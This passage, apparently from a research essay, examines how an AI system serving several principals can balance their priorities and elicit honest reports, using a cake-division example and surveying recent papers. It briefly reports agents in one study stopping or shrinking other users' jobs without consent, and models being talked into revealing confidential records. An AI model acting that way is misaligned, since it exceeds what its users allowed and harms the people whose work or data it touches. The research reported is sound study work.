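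The result determines the starting weights, which are inversely proportional to the gains. Alice gains 4.5 and Bob gains 20.25, so her weight is 9/11 and his is 2/11. With those weights, the bet and the second plan score equally under Critch's formula. Nash's rule also resolves this tie by setting the odds of the lottery.

This would fill the first two gaps in Critch's list if everyone knew the walk-away values. It might also encourage the race he wants to prevent. Alice got better terms because she had a better alternative, so a company or a government could improve its terms by starting work on a rival system. Nash's rule also counts gains that rest on mistaken beliefs, because it divides what people expect to receive. In the cake bet, their expectations add up to nearly two cakes.

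### When the loser wants to leave

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob will prefer any plan that gives him a slice, even though he accepted the bet for good reasons. The theorem covers only policies that the principals fix at the start. Critch and Russell acknowledge that more attractive contracts will help only if the principals remain "willing to uphold the contract" once its bets are settled. They defer the case where principals keep some control over the running system to later work. A principal may have little warning of losing, as in the frozen lake simulations.

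The more firmly a shared system binds its principals to a bargain, the harder it is for them to stop it for a good reason. A system that nobody could stop would make Bob keep to the agreement, but the principals may need to stop a system that malfunctions. Direction 25 would therefore give each of them a switch for doing so, which Bob could also use simply because he had lost.

Alice and Bob could instead make a smaller bet. Suppose either person can stop the robot after seeing the colour and would then get something worth 10. The robot could then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the person who predicted the colour gets the whole cake, and if it lands tails, the robot splits the cake evenly. The other person expects half of 20, or 10, and so gains nothing by stopping the robot, provided nobody can intervene between the toss and the cutting. Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob each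 expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. That is halfway between the split and the full bet, and it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. The more the loser could get by stopping the robot, the smaller the bet has to be, and if stopping it is worth 20, only the even split is left.

### Manipulation and careless beliefs

Critch and Krueger name two possible side effects of research on Direction 24. People could use the techniques to manipulate others in ways they would not endorse. And if a system can always find a plan that everyone accepts, people no longer have to settle their factual disputes to get things done, so their beliefs may become less accurate over time.

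The cake example suggests how the first might happen. While Alice and Bob disagree, a mediator can offer each of them a plan they value at 27. If the mediator showed them both a photograph of the cake, the best equal offer would be worth 20. A company paid according to how pleased its clients are with their plans would therefore profit from leaving the dispute alone or making it worse.

Priority shifting seems to help with the second problem, because it rewards principals whose priors predict well. Another reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper liked this feature and thought it removed the temptation to supply a model one doesn't believe. If a council will lose influence when its forecast fails, it does have a reason to check the forecast before it signs.

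However, the plan rewards principals for being accurate only about what the system observes. A council can be badly wrong about slow damage that no sensor records and lose nothing. The reward also depends on being more accurate than the other principals, so a principal can earn it and still be quite inaccurate. In Blume and Easley's leading example, if every trader is wrong, prices eventually reflect the mistaken belief of the trader closest to the truth.

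Priority shifting can also discourage people from sharing what they know. Suppose Bob privately learns that the cake is green. If he tells Alice and she believes him, they no longer disagree, so they have nothing to bet on, and with equal weights he gets half the cake, worth 20. If he says nothing, he gets all of it, worth 30. Alice could offer him extra weight in return for the information, as Critch suggests, but only the whole cake would match what Bob gets by keeping quiet.

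## Can the system get honest answers, and what has later work achieved?

Bob can gain by keeping quiet about a green cake, and both he and Alice can gain by lying to the robot. The formula for a Pareto optimal policy takes each principal's utility function and prior as given. A real system has to ask for these or infer them from the principals' behavior, and the principals know their answers will affect the plan. Rewarding principals for engaging honestly is the third subproblem of Direction 24. A procedure is *incentive compatible* if no principal gains by misreporting beliefs or values.

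### Two profitable lies

People can gain by exaggerating their values. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the cake's colour and have equal weights. If both report their true values of 0, 20 and 30 for none, half and all of the cake, the robot splits it. But if Alice triples her numbers to 0, 60 and 90, she gets the whole cake, because giving it to her scores 0.5 × 90 = 45 and splitting it scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. Bob can restore the split by tripling his numbers too, but then each has a reason to go higher still. Making everyone use a scale from 0 to 30 would stop this particular lie.

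It would not stop lies about beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the cake is red, and Bob thinks the chance is 10 per cent. If Alice reports her belief honestly, a red cake raises her weight to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and she gets all of it. A green cake lowers her weight to 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31, just under the 1/3 she needs for a split, so Bob gets everything. By her own belief, she expects 0.6 × 30 = 18.

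If she reports 50 per cent instead, a red cake gives her a weight of 0.83, and she still gets the whole cake. A green cake now gives her a weight of 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, and the robot splits it. She expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18.

In this example, Alice benefits from misreporting her beliefs. An honest report would give her more weight than she needs after a red cake and slightly too little after a green one, so she moves some of her stated probability from red to green. Bob would see the lie as a concession, since it brings her stated view closer to his. The example contradicts one reviewer of the 2018 paper by Desai and colleagues, who thought that priority shifting "eliminates the problem of cheating" because principals want to supply a model that predicts well.

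The reviewer is nearly right in one special case, which is very different from that of two councils sharing a plant. If there are many principals with logarithmic utility and the system can divide the payoff smoothly, Alice's share in each outcome is almost proportional to the probability she reported for that outcome, so the report that maximises her expected utility is very close to her true belief.

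Alice also needs to know roughly what Bob will say. If he puts the chance of red at 27 per cent instead of 10, reporting honestly gets her the whole of a red cake and half of a green one, worth 26. Reporting 50 per cent gets her half of the cake in both cases, worth 20.

### Payments and private reports

Critch and Krueger offer Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions as a model for honest reporting. Such an auction picks the plan with the highest total reported value, and each person pays for the loss that their presence causes everyone else. People therefore have to report their values in money.

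Without Alice, the robot would give Bob the whole cake, which is worth 30 to him. If she reports her values honestly and they split it, his share is worth 20, so she pays the 10 he loses. If she triples her numbers and takes the whole cake, he gets nothing and she pays 30. The same rule works for the lie about beliefs, as long as the robot uses Bob's own belief to calculate what each plan is worth to him.

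| What Alice reports | Value to her of the plan | Her payment | What she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Tripled values | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| True belief, 60 per cent red | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| False belief, 50 per cent red | 26 | 12 | 14 |

Alice ends up with her own value plus Bob's, minus 30. She can't change the 30, so she does best when the robot maximises the true total, which it does if she reports honestly.

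The payments create new problems. Bob pays too, and the money has to go to somebody else, because a refund that depended on the reports could give people a reason to lie again. A rich council could also outbid a poor one for the same heat. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider payments impractical in many cases and look for methods that work without them.

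Critch and Krueger also suggest that people report to the system privately, which would hide the information Alice needs to choose a good lie. But the plan can reveal what someone reported. If the robot splits a green cake, Bob can work out that Alice put the chance of green above 45 per cent. Private reports also conflict with the theorem's assumption of common knowledge.

Critch and Krueger point to differential privacy as protection against such leaks but do not work out the details. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's report changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so no lie could raise Alice's expected utility by more than about 10.5 per cent. The limit that protects her privacy therefore also weakens her motive to lie.

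However, honest reports have equally little effect. Even if Alice and Bob both changed their reports completely, the probability of any plan could rise by only about 22 per cent. Differential privacy suits a system with thousands of principals, whose small influences add up. For two councils, it would produce a plan that hardly depends on what either wants.

### Learning from what people do

A system could also watch what principals do, since actions can be harder to fake than words. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (July 2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues modelled a robot that acts for several people and must learn their values from their behaviour. Critch joined them for a December paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020).

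Both papers start from a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 about procedures that give every participant a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people may have any preferences at all, such a procedure must let one person choose, allow only two possible outcomes, or pick at random between rules of these kinds, and none of these is an attractive way to run a shared power plant.

The July paper tests the problem on a small grid, where a robot infers a single set of values from two people's pooled demonstrations. The second person did best by acting honestly when the two wanted similar things, but did better with a misleading route when they cared about different things. The December paper shows that a computer can find such a route quickly, so the difficulty of planning a lie does not protect the system.

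The proposed remedy is a *collegial* mechanism, in which people first do part of the work themselves and live with the results. Alice might cut several cakes of her own before the robot cuts one for both of them. If she misrepresents her tastes when cutting her own cakes, she has to eat what she chose. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues prove that honesty is best for everyone once people care enough about the results of their own work compared with the robot's. With the cake's values of 20 and 30, their formula requires Alice's own cutting to matter more than three times as much to her as the robot's.

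Smaller stakes also make honest answers more likely. In a vote between three options with three voters, a voter's best choice depends on the other votes for a third of possible utility functions. If voters also receive the option they vote for, and care about it as much as the result, the proportion falls to a ninth. The December paper's real example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to repeat racist remarks within a day. People would have had more to lose by doing this from their work accounts.

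This remedy works least well for powerful systems, where Direction 24 matters most. People delegate to such a system so that it will do most of the work, and the more it does, the less their own actions matter by comparison. Behaviour also depends on both beliefs and values, and the methods in the two papers infer only values. For example, a council that burns its own fuel in November may expect a mild winter or may just want low bills.

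Demonstrations can also fail to reveal a compromise. Left alone, Alice and Bob would each take a whole cake, so the robot would never learn that half is worth 20 to each of them. The December paper proposes letting people choose in turn and granting each person an option only once, which reveals their second and third choices.

### The price of honest feedback

Recent work has moved to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers who want to steer the final model and can misreport their preferences to do so. They call a method *strategyproof* if honest labelling is each person's best strategy whatever the others do.

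They show that under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can reduce the group's average welfare almost to zero even when a nearly perfect result is available. The labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. With ten labellers, that is a tenth. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies an impossibility theorem like the one above. A strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed labeller, whose wishes may be terrible for the rest, or choose between two fixed options, which may be worthless to everyone.

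They then offer a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature, takes the median for every feature, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious estimate based on those medians. Exaggerating has limited effect on a median. If three people want a room at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the median is 20, and it stays at 20 if the third person asks for 30. The gain from lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons, and if the number of labellers grows too, the chosen policy approaches the best one.

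The guarantee holds only if the system can set each feature independently of the others. Dividing the cake violates this condition, because a larger share for Alice means a smaller one for Bob. A median of two reports also offers little protection against dishonest reports, so the method suits a large public better than two councils.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study two simpler rules. *Voting by issues* decides each question by which side people favour, regardless of how strongly they feel. A *random dictatorship* picks a person by lottery and follows that person's wishes. Both are strategyproof in their model, because exaggeration has no effect on either. In the cake example, a random dictatorship with equal odds would give the whole cake to either Alice or Bob. Each would expect 15, compared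 with 20 from the split that neither would choose alone.

In the worst case, when a few people care very much about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, the loss from a random dictatorship has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last made by 2,387 people. The rule lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare in each, because that pattern did not arise. Some people still ended up worse off than under a model that chose at random. A designer can prevent this by setting a minimum for each person, which amounts to adding weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below it. That could help with walk-away values, but it would lower the average somewhat.

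These results concern conflicts of value, so they don't cover Alice's lie about red cakes, where the system has to weigh two forecasts. The closest method to priority shifting here is a 2024 one by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it as identifying the most accurate labeller over time and adjusting everyone's weights to encourage honesty. But its labellers care about the system's estimate of their preferences, whereas principals care about what the system does. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adds that other schemes for adapting weights largely assume honest reports.

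### Drafting a statement that a divided group can accept

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it with 5,734 participants. Members of a group write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how far each member would endorse them. The members criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

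Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That lead is modest, but a machine can mediate many more groups at once than a person can. Groups disagreed less after the mediated discussions, but not after discussions without a mediator.

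This work addresses the first subproblem, conflicts of preference, but partly avoids it by changing people's minds. It also doesn't produce a plan. Both councils could endorse a statement about "responsible use of fuel" and still disagree about whether to burn it in November. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics of the machine and concludes from them that endorsement is not a sufficient measure of success, and that people should also be able to trace and contest how the system used their contributions.

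Participants may have a reason to be dishonest here too. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine represented majority and minority views in proportion at first, but gave minority views too much weight after the round of criticism. A participant who knew this might gain by overstating an objection.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) tested the use of AI at an earlier stage, before the group discussion. In a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups, some participants first talked through their views with a chatbot that asked questions without steering them. Their groups then scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no reflection and 0.27 compared with reflecting alone. The effect was largest in groups that disagreed. This is relevant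 to the third subproblem because people explained their reasons better, but the chatbot gave them no new protection if they were honest.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Christiano's default route gives each person their own AI system and lets the systems deal with each other. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared that arrangement with a single shared agent. They ran five recent models through 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete for something scarce. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In another, developers compete to get their changes into a software release. In a third, urgent patients call a clinic with no free appointments.

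The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models. The separate agents could send each other messages. For the first two tasks, the figures are percentages of the best achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Task | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
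|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth set, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. With separate agents, the request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it.

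Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

Paliskara and colleagues also found that fairly simple rules could reverse the result. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents to 95.3 per cent, above the shared agent. In the computing task, teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent once they had a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. This gives Christiano's view some support, because separate agents did well once they had suitable institutions. But somebody has to set them up, and rival owners may not agree on a leader.

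The study addresses conflicts of preference. Its users don't have conflicting forecasts, and they can't lie or leave. In the computing task, the agents judge a job's importance from its owner's account of the deadline and the consequences. A user who exaggerated both would be misreporting, as Alice did when she tripled her numbers.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well a single agent handles conflicting instructions from its users. They ran 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one test, a chief executive tells the agent to halt a project and an engineer tells it to continue, and the agent should follow the more senior person. Conflict made nearly all the models less accurate at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62.

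This tests obedience to a known ranking, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, but two councils of equal standing have no ranking. Their other tests are more relevant to the third subproblem. In one, the agent guards confidential records while some users try to talk it into revealing them. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who had a right to the information. A council would have reason to hesitate before giving either model a private forecast.

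The agent also does worse when users withhold information. When arranging a meeting, the best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 85.2 per cent of cases if users stated their full availability at the start, and in 75 per cent if they revealed only part of it.
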